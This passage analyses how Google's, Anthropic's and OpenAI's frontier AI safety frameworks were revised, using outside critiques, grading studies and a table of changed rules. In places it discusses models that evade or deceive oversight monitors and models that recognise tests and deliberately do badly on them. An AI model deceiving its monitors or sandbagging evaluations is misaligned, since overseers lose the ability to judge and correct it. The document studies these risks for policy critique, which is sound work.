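The new section defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning in high-stakes uses. A model reaches the second level when that monitor is no longer enough. Google had no safeguard for the second level and listed developing one as future work.

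In version 3.0, Google called its section on misalignment "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. It had previously described the monitor as "an effective mitigation" but now called it "one possible mitigation". Flynn and colleagues nevertheless presented the edition as an expansion of Google's approach to misalignment. They had a basis for this, because Google now required a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before wide internal use of any model that had reached a critical level for AI research. Version 3.0 therefore strengthened the protection against misaligned models that are good at AI research, but weakened it for those that are only good at deception.

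Version 3.1 partly reversed this. The first instrumental reasoning level returned almost word for word as a Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". Google must now periodically assess the risk from any model that reaches this level, including from high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. This rule is firmer than the illustration it replaced, but Google now classes the ability under significant harm, below the severe harm that defines a critical level.

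The framework no longer includes the second instrumental reasoning level, so a model that can deceive its monitors but cannot speed up AI research has no critical level of its own. Google would presumably consider such a model in its periodic assessments, where it may take its defences into account. But Google did not include this removal in its list of changes, and seven months earlier it had described the level as a subject of active research.

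### Security that depends on other companies

Version 1.0 set out five levels of security for model weights. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice, such as multi-factor authentication. At level 4, people would generally have no access to the weights. Google did not say which level each danger required, but it promised to work that out.

Version 2.0 used RAND's security scale in place of Google's own. It recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that fully automate it. By Google's rough conversion, the first step above ordinary practice in version 1.0 had corresponded to RAND's level 3. Google had never promised that step for weapons or cyberattacks, so it broke no rule, but readers of version 1.0 could reasonably have expected a higher level than 2.

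Google called these levels recommendations to the whole field, and wrote that they would be "of limited social utility" if only some companies adopted them. This resembles Anthropic's later argument about pausing alone. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief will steal from the one with the weakest security, so stronger security at the others achieves little. The argument fails for a company whose model is clearly ahead, because a thief cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. It also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

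In version 2.0, Google also said that its own adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether others adopted similar protocols. It deleted that sentence in version 3.0 without comment, but added competitors' practices to its decision criteria. Google may consider its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. When it judges whether a release is safe enough, it may also take into account that a comparable public model has weaker safeguards. A careless competitor can therefore still lower Google's standard, and Google has not promised to announce when this happens.

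Google changed its safeguards against misuse at the same time as its security levels. Version 1.0 also had four levels of misuse safeguards. At the third, Google would set a target in advance, aimed at keeping incidents below a specified number, and release the model only after tests showed that the safeguards met it. In version 2.0, Google applied a single procedure to every critical capability level, in which staff write a safety case and a governance body decides whether it is adequate. Google explained that all critical capabilities warrant this thorough process, which is a good reason to extend the procedure but does not explain why Google dropped the numerical target.

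### Sharper definitions with fewer numbers

Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The new definitions are sharper in that they focus on the worst outcomes, but they are also harder to test.

Version 3.0 changed the threshold for cyberattacks. In version 2.0, a model reached it by cutting the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, a model reaches it by giving enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", though Google does not say how much harm is severe. Version 3.0 compares against a world without generative AI, which is stricter because it also counts help that older models already gave. It also drops a separate level for automating attacks on poorly protected organisations.

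Google's threshold for AI research no longer includes a number. Google's example in version 1.0 was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, and in version 2.0 it was a doubling of AI progress from its 2020–2024 rate. Since version 3.0, progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used", so a model that could speed up research now crosses the threshold only after the acceleration has happened, whereas before it would have crossed it before anyone used it.

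A higher threshold is ambiguous in another way. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that tries to make AI more capable, at a similar cost. "Any team" could mean a single team, perhaps one with fairly routine work, or every such team. Under the second reading, a model would have to be far more capable to reach the threshold, which is the point at which Google should have its strongest security.

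The new phrases mainly leave more to the judgement of the people who apply them. They are no easier to measure than the old figures, and Google did not say that those figures had proved impossible to measure.

The new level for harmful manipulation applies to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. Google added it, labelled as exploratory, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. Both companies could draw on their own models and test results, but they reached opposite conclusions. Google accepted that harm from manipulation develops slowly and that society can defend itself, but treated this as a reason for lighter security rather than a reason to omit the risk. Google had said since 2024 that it would add new domains, so this is a planned extension.

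### What the lower levels of 2026 imply

The framework has always included an early warning. A model that reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below a critical level, may reach that critical level before its next assessment. The Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 mark a smaller danger than the critical levels do. The one for CBRN weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm".

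Before April 2026, such a model crossed no threshold in the framework. Google must have concluded that some dangers below its critical levels deserved formal treatment, which suggests that the original weapons thresholds were too high to be the only ones. The sharper definitions of September 2025 may have contributed, since limiting a critical level to the worst outcomes leaves more dangers below it. With the deceptive model, by contrast, Google first called the abilities critical and then moved them to the lower tier.

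A more innocent explanation is that Google was extending the framework as planned. Version 1.0 listed misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as possible additions, and version 2.0 included all of them. Google also wrote in 2025 that it applied safeguards before models reached critical levels. This explains much of what Google added between 2024 and 2026, but not what it deleted. It explains the tracked levels less well, because the first two editions mention new domains and higher levels within existing domains, but never lower levels.

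The other main change in version 3.1 raised the recommended security for all three kinds of misuse to "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in May 2025, when it excluded employees with access to the weights from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers.

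Google named the attackers it wanted to stop but did not say why its assessment of them had changed. It even kept its old argument for modest security, which is that the people who would benefit most from a model that helps build weapons are unlikely to be capable of stealing one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the company committed to a higher standard. This slightly overstates the change, since Google still only recommends the security level and may settle for less if its rivals do.

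The list of changes is also incomplete. Rijo counts three of its six entries as editorial. The list omits that Google used to have to update the framework at least once a year and now has to review it instead. It also omits that whether internal use requires a safety case now depends on the risk of the use rather than its scale, so a small team using a model to build security systems is now covered, but a company-wide rollout for routine office work may not be.

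### The late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, Google had promised to publish reports on significant new models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it also promised to disclose capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) reported.

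Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune found that Google still had not published one. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

In the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised regular reports on tests for dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Within 23 days, by 9 May, it had removed that sentence. Google may have decided to put such results in the card itself, which it now said it might update with new evaluations, but the revised introduction does not mention the earlier promise.

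Fortune reported that the first card also drew criticism from Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, who found it meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

Neither set of promises gave a deadline in days, so Google could argue that it was slow rather than in breach. But a report three weeks later came too late for people who wanted to judge the risks of a model already in public use. The episode belongs under "missed", but the promises Google missed were those it made to governments. In its own framework, Google had promised only to aim to inform the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk, so it could publish nothing about an ordinary release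 and still comply.

### How recent reports apply the framework

Google's documentation has since improved considerably. In November 2025, Google published a separate report, the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, on how it had applied the framework to that model. The report covers the four main domains of version 3.0 and, like that version, treats misalignment as exploratory. For weapons, evaluators looked for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give an attacker meaningful help, then considered the harm that might follow.

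Gemini 3 Pro, and its successor in February 2026, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' documents, quotes Google as saying that the newer model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required". Google kept safeguards against cyberattacks in place. Outsiders cannot tell how far below the critical level the two models were, because the definition no longer contains the factor of ten. Under version 3.1, Google may also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from posing the danger.

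On 30 September 2026 Google limited Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to selected users for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The framework allows Google to count a small, private release as less risky. On 13 October the company published an account of its precautions, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

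The accompanying safety report runs to more than 90 pages. In it, Google assesses the model against both critical and tracked levels and includes independent tests for each kind of misuse. Although the framework does not require it, Google also considers in the weapons section whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them.

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. If version 2.0 had still applied, a reader could have asked whether progress was below twice its 2020–2024 rate. METR had a specific factor of two to check when it examined Anthropic that autumn, but someone with the same access to Google would first have to decide what "substantially" means in the framework's newer wording.

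### The problem of unexplained changes

In four editions of its framework, Google has not listed any case in which it failed to follow the previous edition. Anthropic listed four such cases in October 2024 alone. Google may have followed its rules more closely, looked less hard for failures, or not disclosed them. Its rules were also harder to break, because a company that "aims" to test at certain intervals or "recommends" a level of security has not strictly broken a rule if it misses an interval or falls short of that level.

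Judging companies by how many broken rules they admit to favours those that disclose less. If two companies each break ten of their rules, and one discloses eight cases while the other discloses one, the second will look eight times as reliable, and the first will learn that candour damages its reputation. Comparing successive versions of a policy avoids part of this bias, because readers can see that a rule was deleted whether or not the company mentions it. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing a marked-up copy with each recent version of its policy, according to its policy page. Google links to its old editions, but readers have to compare them themselves.

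Comparing the texts cannot show why Google dropped a rule. If its researchers found that they could not measure a sixfold buffer, the deletion is as strong evidence against the insider-knowledge claim as Anthropic's admission. If they could have kept to the schedule but found it inconvenient, the deletion is little evidence of what they knew.

Google probably has much of the missing information. Since September 2025, the framework has required at least one assessment a year of Google's adherence to it, for review by the company's governance bodies. Google has not promised to publish the results.

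## What people outside the companies said before the revisions

A bad rule is evidence against insiders' judgment in particular only if someone outside the company could have seen the fault at the time. If nobody could, it mostly shows how hard the problem was. After a rule fails, many people remember doubting it, so the best evidence is what they wrote before the company changed it.

### An idea from outside the companies

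The idea of a scaling policy came from ARC Evals (now METR), which doesn't build frontier models. When Anthropic announced the first RSP in September 2023, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework and thanked the group for its expertise, particularly on tests of autonomous abilities.

ARC Evals published its own explanation a week later, now available as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). ARC Evals wanted each developer to state which test results would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would catch warning signs early, and whether it was prepared to pause. It also wanted outsiders to be able to check that the developer kept its commitments.

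Some of the errors also came from outside the companies. The group gave autonomous replication as one of its two main examples of a dangerous ability, and warned that a model with this ability might spread to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down. Anthropic and Google both wrote thresholds for this ability, and both later decided they had overrated it.

METR was more far-sighted about competition. It warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it proposed an exception for that case. A developer could continue only after exhausting other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR wrote this before any company had to deal with the problem, and more than a year before Anthropic and OpenAI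 added their competitor clauses.

METR also cautioned that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new. It could not be sure that anyone would develop tests that caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. But it did not foresee results as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's biology tests. Karnofsky, who helped word METR's explanation, wrote in 2026 that part of it had overestimated how much the world would learn from such tests.

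### The objections of the first year

Critics responded within weeks. On 25 October 2023 Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, published a long critique, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, under his forum name, simeon_c. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, compared the first RSP with British government guidance. Others argued on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, discussed the policies with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

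| Objection | Who raised it | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The thresholds give no acceptable probability of harm | Campos, IAPS | None of the three companies added one |
| An exception for careless rivals "kills commitments" | Campos | Anthropic widened its exception in 2024 and made delays depend on rivals in 2026 |
| "Misuse" is too broad for a single threshold | IAPS | Anthropic set a separate threshold for CBRN weapons in October 2024 |
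| The promise to define ASL-4 is an IOU | Habryka and Greenblatt | Anthropic partly fulfilled it, then withdrew it in March 2025 |
| Developers should have to prove safety | A LessWrong commenter | Anthropic accepted this burden in October 2024, then dropped it for AI research in 2026 |
| Adequate safeguards could take too long | Karnofsky | He gave this as a reason for withdrawing the promise to pause |

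The first objection comes from ordinary risk management, in which an operator sets a maximum probability for a given harm and then shows that the risk stays below it. Campos cited the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designs to limit core damage to one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos replied that it makes a huge difference whether "unlikely" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

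IAPS found that other industries set the maximum tolerable frequency of events that kill at least 1,000 people between one in 10,000 and one in 10 billion a year. The "broadly acceptable" frequency is generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively proposed the broadly acceptable range for the ASL-3 threshold and the maximum tolerable range for ASL-4, and thought Anthropic's existing thresholds probably exceeded both.

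The criticism was right, and in 2026 Anthropic made one of its weapons thresholds more specific. The proposed solution is more doubtful. A laboratory trial could not establish whether current models help novices, so no test could show that the yearly risk of a catastrophe was below one in a million. A threshold like that might have been as unworkable as the sixfold buffer.

Campos answered that nuclear engineers had very little data when they began estimating the chance of rare accidents, and that they improved with practice. He proposed an independent panel of forecasters and risk experts who would publish estimates of, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state steals an ASL-3 model. These estimates would have been guesses, like the forecasts of Anthropic's own staff, but they would at least have shown the public how much informed people disagreed.

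Campos informally consulted forecasters and researchers, who put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 system causing human extinction above 1%, with some going as high as 5%. Anthropic has had ASL-3 models in use since May 2025. Even at 5% a year, the chance of getting through the 18 months since then safely would be over 90%, so the lack of a catastrophe is almost no evidence about who was right.

Campos's best prediction was about the exception concerning rivals, which he named the "white knight clause". He argued that every company believes it is more responsible than the others and could use the clause to justify racing ahead. He also advised developers to publish two separate lists, one of what they would do voluntarily and one of what would be enough to manage the risk. They could promise to follow the second if all other large developers did too, under reliable enforcement. Anthropic adopted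 much of this structure 28 months later, in version 3.0 of its policy. Campos wanted governments to impose the second list, which they haven't done.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to him within hours. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but thought they would make it easier to pass better regulation later. So at least one insider also saw the weakness, and their disagreement was about politics. Both were partly right, since California built its law on the companies' frameworks but let the companies write those frameworks themselves.

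### The IOU and the burden of proof

A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic could fulfil its ASL-4 promise with a blog post that defined the level and named some alignment technique, so the promise would never stop the company when it wanted to continue. A defender answered that the promise was deliberately open-ended, because nobody could see far enough ahead to write the later rules.

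In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt estimated that, if no model reached ASL-3 first, Anthropic had about a 60% chance of producing tests and reasonably specific safeguards for ASL-4 within two years. Habryka roughly agreed, but worried that in the other 40% of cases the promise would go unfulfilled after persuading people to stop pressing Anthropic about building dangerous AI.

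A model did need ASL-3 safeguards within the two years, so nobody can score the forecast as stated. By then Anthropic had produced tests for biological weapons but no description of the safeguards. The critics were right that the promise was loose, but less right that it could not constrain Anthropic, which found it inconvenient enough to withdraw.

The same commenter, an outsider with no special access, objected that the new policies let a developer keep scaling until someone found clear signs of danger, whereas other high-risk industries have to show that they are safe. About a year later Anthropic accepted the burden of showing safety, one of the most useful changes it has made to its policy, and this led it to protect Claude Opus 4.

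Forecasters also took the early promises fairly seriously. A prediction market at the time gave a 35% chance that Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause for at least a month. Anthropic announced no such pause when the ASL-3 security standard took effect in 2025. It had narrowed the standard eight days earlier. It is easy to overlook the possibility that a company will narrow its own rule when asking only whether it will be able to meet it.

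### Karnofsky's doubts in 2023

Karnofsky is hard to classify as an insider or an outsider. When he published an essay on pausing and scaling policies in October 2023, he did not yet work at Anthropic, but he disclosed that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

In the essay he put the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10%. If that happened, he wrote, sufficient protection in time would not be realistic. Information security alone could take years to build up, and nobody could predict when the scientific advances needed for alignment would come. If it were up to him, the whole world would pause. Because it wasn't, he supported scaling policies as a compromise that people with very different views of the risk could accept. He added that regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be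 stricter than the rules companies impose on themselves.

In 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, he defended the decision with nearly the same argument. He had therefore seen the main difficulty less than two months after Anthropic introduced its policy. He still promoted ambitious targets, expecting the companies to object to any they could not meet. In this case, trust in insiders' knowledge helped produce an unrealistic rule.

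### What the critics missed

None of these critics objected to the sixfold safety buffer, although Anthropic had published the numbers they needed to see its weakness. Campos even listed "definitions of safety margins for known unknowns" as one of ARC Evals' useful contributions.

Outsiders also disagreed about whether good tests were possible. Greenblatt thought people should be able to design reasonably good tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4. Habryka expected companies to train their models to pass whatever tests they were given, and doubted that any test would withstand commercial pressure. The biology results fit Habryka's pessimism better, although those tests failed for a different reason. In a later review of the conversation, Greenblatt wrote that he had become more cynical about tests defined in advance. He suggested that companies let a third party examine all the evidence, including internal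 information, and then publish its own view of the risk. METR did something close to this at Anthropic in 2026.

Even Stein-Perlman did not point out that OpenAI's second framework was ambiguous about autonomy, the fault that later caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Claims of foresight after the event

When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. He asked people to note that he had been right to call it empty. A LessWrong reader then asked for a link to anywhere Yudkowsky had said so in advance. The reader had searched and found only general scepticism about companies' incentives and a remark that seemed to give Anthropic some credit for testing its models as they grew.

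Another participant replied that Yudkowsky had made predictions of this kind at an event in 2024, loudly and in front of more than 30 people, some of them Anthropic employees. If that memory is accurate, he did predict it, but nobody else can check exactly what he predicted or how confident he was. The reader contrasted this with Mikhail Samin, who had argued in a public post three months before the change that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed.

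The word "empty" also goes too far, since Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak without something like the policy.

A second argument on the forum was about Anthropic's admission that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. One critic said people had been telling the company this all along. Asked for examples, he conceded that he had only thought it at the time, though he was sure someone had said it. The best example anyone in the exchange gave was a remark by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had said in a recorded conversation that there is a wide range in which one can't tell whether a model is safe.

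They could have cited Campos, who called the thresholds "underspecified" in October 2023 and warned that risks are harder to rule out in a poorly understood system. The person asking had also wanted something more difficult, either a prediction that Anthropic would become unable to rule out a danger long before it could confirm one or a better set of criteria, but nobody supplied either.

### Grading the frameworks

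By 2025, researchers had begun to assess the policies systematically. The most detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria from a risk management framework based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

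Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, where no research breakthrough is needed. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores in the bottom row come closer to reflecting a limit of knowledge, because even a company that combined everyone's best ideas would reach only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

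These percentages depend on the criteria used. Campos co-wrote the paper and led the work on the framework behind its criteria, so the low marks for risk tolerance partly repeat his 2023 objection. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, that a company's practice may differ from its written policy, and that such a young field might naturally score low. The scores also measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is.

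A more lenient method gives a very different impression. For *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked only whether each of the same twelve policies contained certain elements. It found intentions to provide accountability in all twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A company that states only an intention to explore oversight can therefore get full credit for accountability from METR and almost none from SaferAI.

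### Whether OpenAI's second version guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined a single policy more closely. They used affordance theory, which researchers usually apply to physical objects and software to work out what these allow, encourage or force people to do. A policy "requests" an action if people can work around the requirement and "demands" it if they can't.

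"The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices" compares the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. It concludes that the framework prioritizes evaluating some risks in only three of them, and requests those evaluations without requiring them. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its advice or decide without it. The paper also argues that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because version 2 of the framework dropped the Medium grade and requires no extra safeguards below High.

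The main finding is weaker than it sounds. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the framework being "materially nothing more than a PDF file", which is true of every voluntary policy, including much stricter ones. The 21 missing categories include unfair discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, which OpenAI never meant this document to cover. Dropping a grade that had played no part in OpenAI's decisions also does little to encourage anyone to release a model.

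The point about the chief executive is stronger because it comes from the text of the rules and would distinguish this policy from one that gave an outside body a veto. Stelling and colleagues note that California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about exactly this question. It began five months after the analysis by Coggins and colleagues appeared. They had warned readers to separate what such a policy claims from what it commits the company to do, but none of their three main findings concerned the disputed sentence.

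### Low scores and later revisions

If the gradings identified faulty rules, companies should have later revised the provisions with low scores, and to some extent they did. In December 2025, SaferAI found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, and four months later Google brought back a formal level for stealthy models. SaferAI also found little independent oversight, and Anthropic then gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order outside reviews. Every company did badly on risk tolerance, and Anthropic then specified the size of the harm more clearly but still gave no probability.

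The largest revision went against what outsiders recommended. Stelling and colleagues hold that a framework should include safety margins and commit the developer to pause if it cannot achieve adequate controls. Anthropic had promised both in 2023 but later dropped both, withdrawing the promise to pause two months after it received the highest overall score.

This kind of grading rewards definite promises, which a company may later be unable to keep, and gives low scores to vague ones, which may never need revising. To predict which rules would fail, the graders would also have had to ask whether the company could keep each promise and would still want to when it became expensive.

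## What the revisions have in common and whether they show misjudgment by insiders

The table sorts sixteen rules from the three scaling policies by type. The last column records whether anyone outside the companies is known to have published a relevant objection before the company acted.

| Type | What the rule required | What became of it | Company's reason | Label | Earlier outside objection |
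|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Anthropic: tests every three months | Extended to six months | Time for thorough tests | Missed, vague | None known |
| Fixed number | Anthropic: elicitation worth 1% of training cost | Effort of a realistic attacker | Methods go out of date | Misjudged | None known |
| Fixed number | OpenAI: tests at every doubling of effective compute | Tests before relevant releases | None | Unexplained | None known |
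| Fixed number | Google: tests at every sixfold rise | "Regularly", then before release | None | Unexplained | None known |
| Forecast | Anthropic: alarms set sixfold below the danger | Informal forecasts | Could not predict the distance | Unworkable | None known |
| Forecast | Anthropic: ASL-4 tests defined before training ASL-3 models | Withdrawn | Thresholds do not come in levels | Misjudged | Yes, as too loose |
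| Threshold in words | Anthropic and Google: safeguards for self-copying models | Demoted or removed | Danger overrated | Misjudged | No, outsiders had proposed it |
| Threshold in words | Anthropic: a level for AI that speeds up AI research | Reworded four times, then declared met | Unclear, hard to apply | Vague | Yes, to one wording |
| Threshold in words | Anthropic: a level for AI that "significantly helps" with new weapons | Must replace a leading specialist | Closer to the feared danger | Vague | Yes, to similar wording |
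| Threshold in words | OpenAI: misalignment safeguards for High hacking models used internally | Applied only if the model is also autonomous | Text did not match intention | Vague, perhaps missed | None known |
| Safeguard | OpenAI: a second risk score with safeguards on | A written Safeguards Report | Flawed method | Misjudged | None known |
| Safeguard | Anthropic: classifiers and related ASL-3 protections | In force since May 2025 | No change | Held, with one serious lapse | Not applicable |
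| Safeguard | Anthropic: weights protected from most insiders | Employees with access excluded | Theft adds little risk | Unclear | Only afterwards |
| Safeguard | Google: security level 2 against misuse | Level 2+ | To stop insiders and non-state attackers | Misjudged | None known |
| Promise affected by rivals | Anthropic: pause until safeguards are ready | Delay depends on competitors | Rivals would overtake it | Competitive, political | Yes |
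| Promise affected by rivals | OpenAI: safeguards whatever rivals do | Competitor clause added | A careless rival raises overall risk | Competitive | Yes, to such clauses in general |

Fifteen of these rules did not last as written, and outsiders had objected to five of them in advance. The companies did best with protections that their engineers could build and test by attacking them, and worst with rules that required a prediction.

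The revisions removed most of the fixed numbers from the policies. But Anthropic's 2024 rewrite kept its fourfold trigger for new tests, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement still specifies a fivefold speedup, though no model is known to have reached that threshold.

Both forecasts failed, and Anthropic now plans less far ahead. GovAI points out that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond existing models, while the new one covers only the next level. Anthropic did make one good forecast in 2023, that the ASL-3 requirements would matter within a year or two.

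Companies tended to reword their verbal thresholds rather than drop them, and evaluators still struggle to tell when a model has crossed one. The threshold for helping novices make weapons was as vague as the rest, but it worked in May 2025 because Anthropic had to apply safeguards to any model it could not show to be below the threshold.

The ASL-3 classifiers have the best record of the safeguards. Anthropic says that some other companies have since built similar ones against biological weapons. The exceptions are that contractors worked without the filters and that Anthropic narrowed the footnote on insiders before anyone could test it.

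The promises that depend on what rivals do became more lenient, with one exception. GovAI notes that since February 2026 Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Rivals can therefore raise Anthropic's standard, though a careless rival can still free it from having to delay.

### From revision to misjudgment

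The argument that these revisions count against the insiders has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who train frontier models wrote the rules, with all the knowledge that the insider-knowledge claim attributes to them.
2. Within three years, their companies replaced, narrowed or failed to follow many of the rules.
3. A rule that fails so soon was badly judged when its authors wrote it.
4. The authors misjudged matters that people are supposed to learn by training frontier models.
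5. Therefore, training frontier models is not enough to equip people to write workable rules for them.

The first two premises are fairly safe, although METR helped Anthropic with its first policy. The dispute is about the other two.

Even if all four hold, the conclusion contradicts only half of the insider-knowledge claim. People who make the claim usually mean both that inside knowledge is enough to write good rules and that nobody can write good rules without it. The failure of insiders' rules can refute the first idea but not the second, because outsiders might have done worse. To refute the second, a critic needs a good rule that outsiders wrote.

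### Four other explanations

The companies announced that they would revise their policies as they learned, so a revision may just be something they planned for. This would undermine premise 3, that a quick failure means poor judgment. A rule that was sensible for older models could easily be a poor one for newer models. Anthropic recalls that in September 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now browse the web, run code and act on their own over many steps.

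Learning explains only some of the revisions. If it explained them all, the companies would have tightened some rules while loosening others, and each change would have followed new evidence. The companies did loosen some rules and tighten others. Among the tightenings, OpenAI lowered its Critical threshold for hacking, Google raised its recommended security, and Anthropic accepted the burden of proof in 2024. But new evidence is often missing. Learning explains the change to Anthropic's replication tasks well, because the company had called them placeholders and later changed its mind about the threat. It does not explain the end of the sixfold buffer, because anyone could have worked out the required precision before the first test. It also does not explain the narrower footnote on insiders, for which Anthropic cited no new finding.

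**Some faults in a rule appear only when staff apply it to a real model.** If most of the failures were of this kind, they would support the insider-knowledge claim, since only insiders had the models. The best example is the biology tests, whose ambiguity became clear only after Anthropic had run them on successive models. Similarly, Anthropic's tests of AI research skill stopped being informative with Claude Opus 4.6.

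One can identify such faults by asking whether a careful reader could have found them from the policy's text alone. Such a reader could have found the buffer's fault. They could also have found the fault in OpenAI's second risk score, because banning abusive customers cannot change a model's answers in a test.

METR and the government testers showed at Anthropic that people with access can also find such faults without having trained the model. So even the biology tests support only a weaker claim, that people who write safety rules need access to the models and the results.

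A company may understand a danger and still prefer a cheaper rule for commercial reasons. In that case premise 4 is false, because the people who wrote the rule were not ignorant. Such a company would probably loosen a rule shortly before it became expensive, cite no new technical evidence, and avoid showing whether it could have met the old rule. Anthropic's footnote on insiders fits all three signs. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex comes close, since OpenAI announced its narrower reading on the day the rule first applied.

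Incentives explain other cases poorly. Anthropic saved little by dropping a safety buffer that it could not calculate. It also applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive. In November 2026, it held back new models until its classifiers improved.

Defenders of the insiders should be careful with this explanation. It can be used to defend the insiders' knowledge, but it is also a reason not to let them write the rules alone. A legislator who accepts it should ask the companies for their data and leave the decision about the rule to someone else.

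**A change in politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them. The promise to pause may have been reasonable given that hope, even though the help did not come. That would again undermine premise 3. If this explanation is right, the company should become more willing to restore the promise when politics improve. By November 2026 there was a White House accord on advanced AI, and Amodei was proposing legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic delayed its next model that month but did not restore the unconditional promise. This is weak evidence against the political explanation, because an accord is not a law and the company has had little time to respond.

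Politics can also make a policy stricter, as when legal obligations led OpenAI to bring persuasion back into a formal framework.

Internal records would separate these explanations much better than published texts. If an engineer wrote in 2023 that nobody could forecast a model's abilities over a sixfold rise in compute, Anthropic knew about the problem and published the rule anyway. If nobody raised it until the first tests, the company had made a real mistake. For the footnote on insiders, the useful record would be a spring 2025 assessment of whether Anthropic could meet the old wording.

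On the public evidence, the sixfold buffer is the strongest case of misjudgment, and none of the four explanations fits it. Google later used the same factor of six for both its buffer and its testing interval, which left no time to run the tests. People who knew how models scale made these errors in arithmetic and forecasting, though the outside critics of 2023 missed the problem too.

### Only precise rules can fail in public

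Ten of the sixteen rows in the table concern Anthropic, one of them jointly with Google. Anthropic also received the highest score when Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks. These two facts are probably related, because outsiders can tell that a company has changed its position only if its original commitment was specific. A company that promises to test "as appropriate", for example, will never have to explain a missed test.

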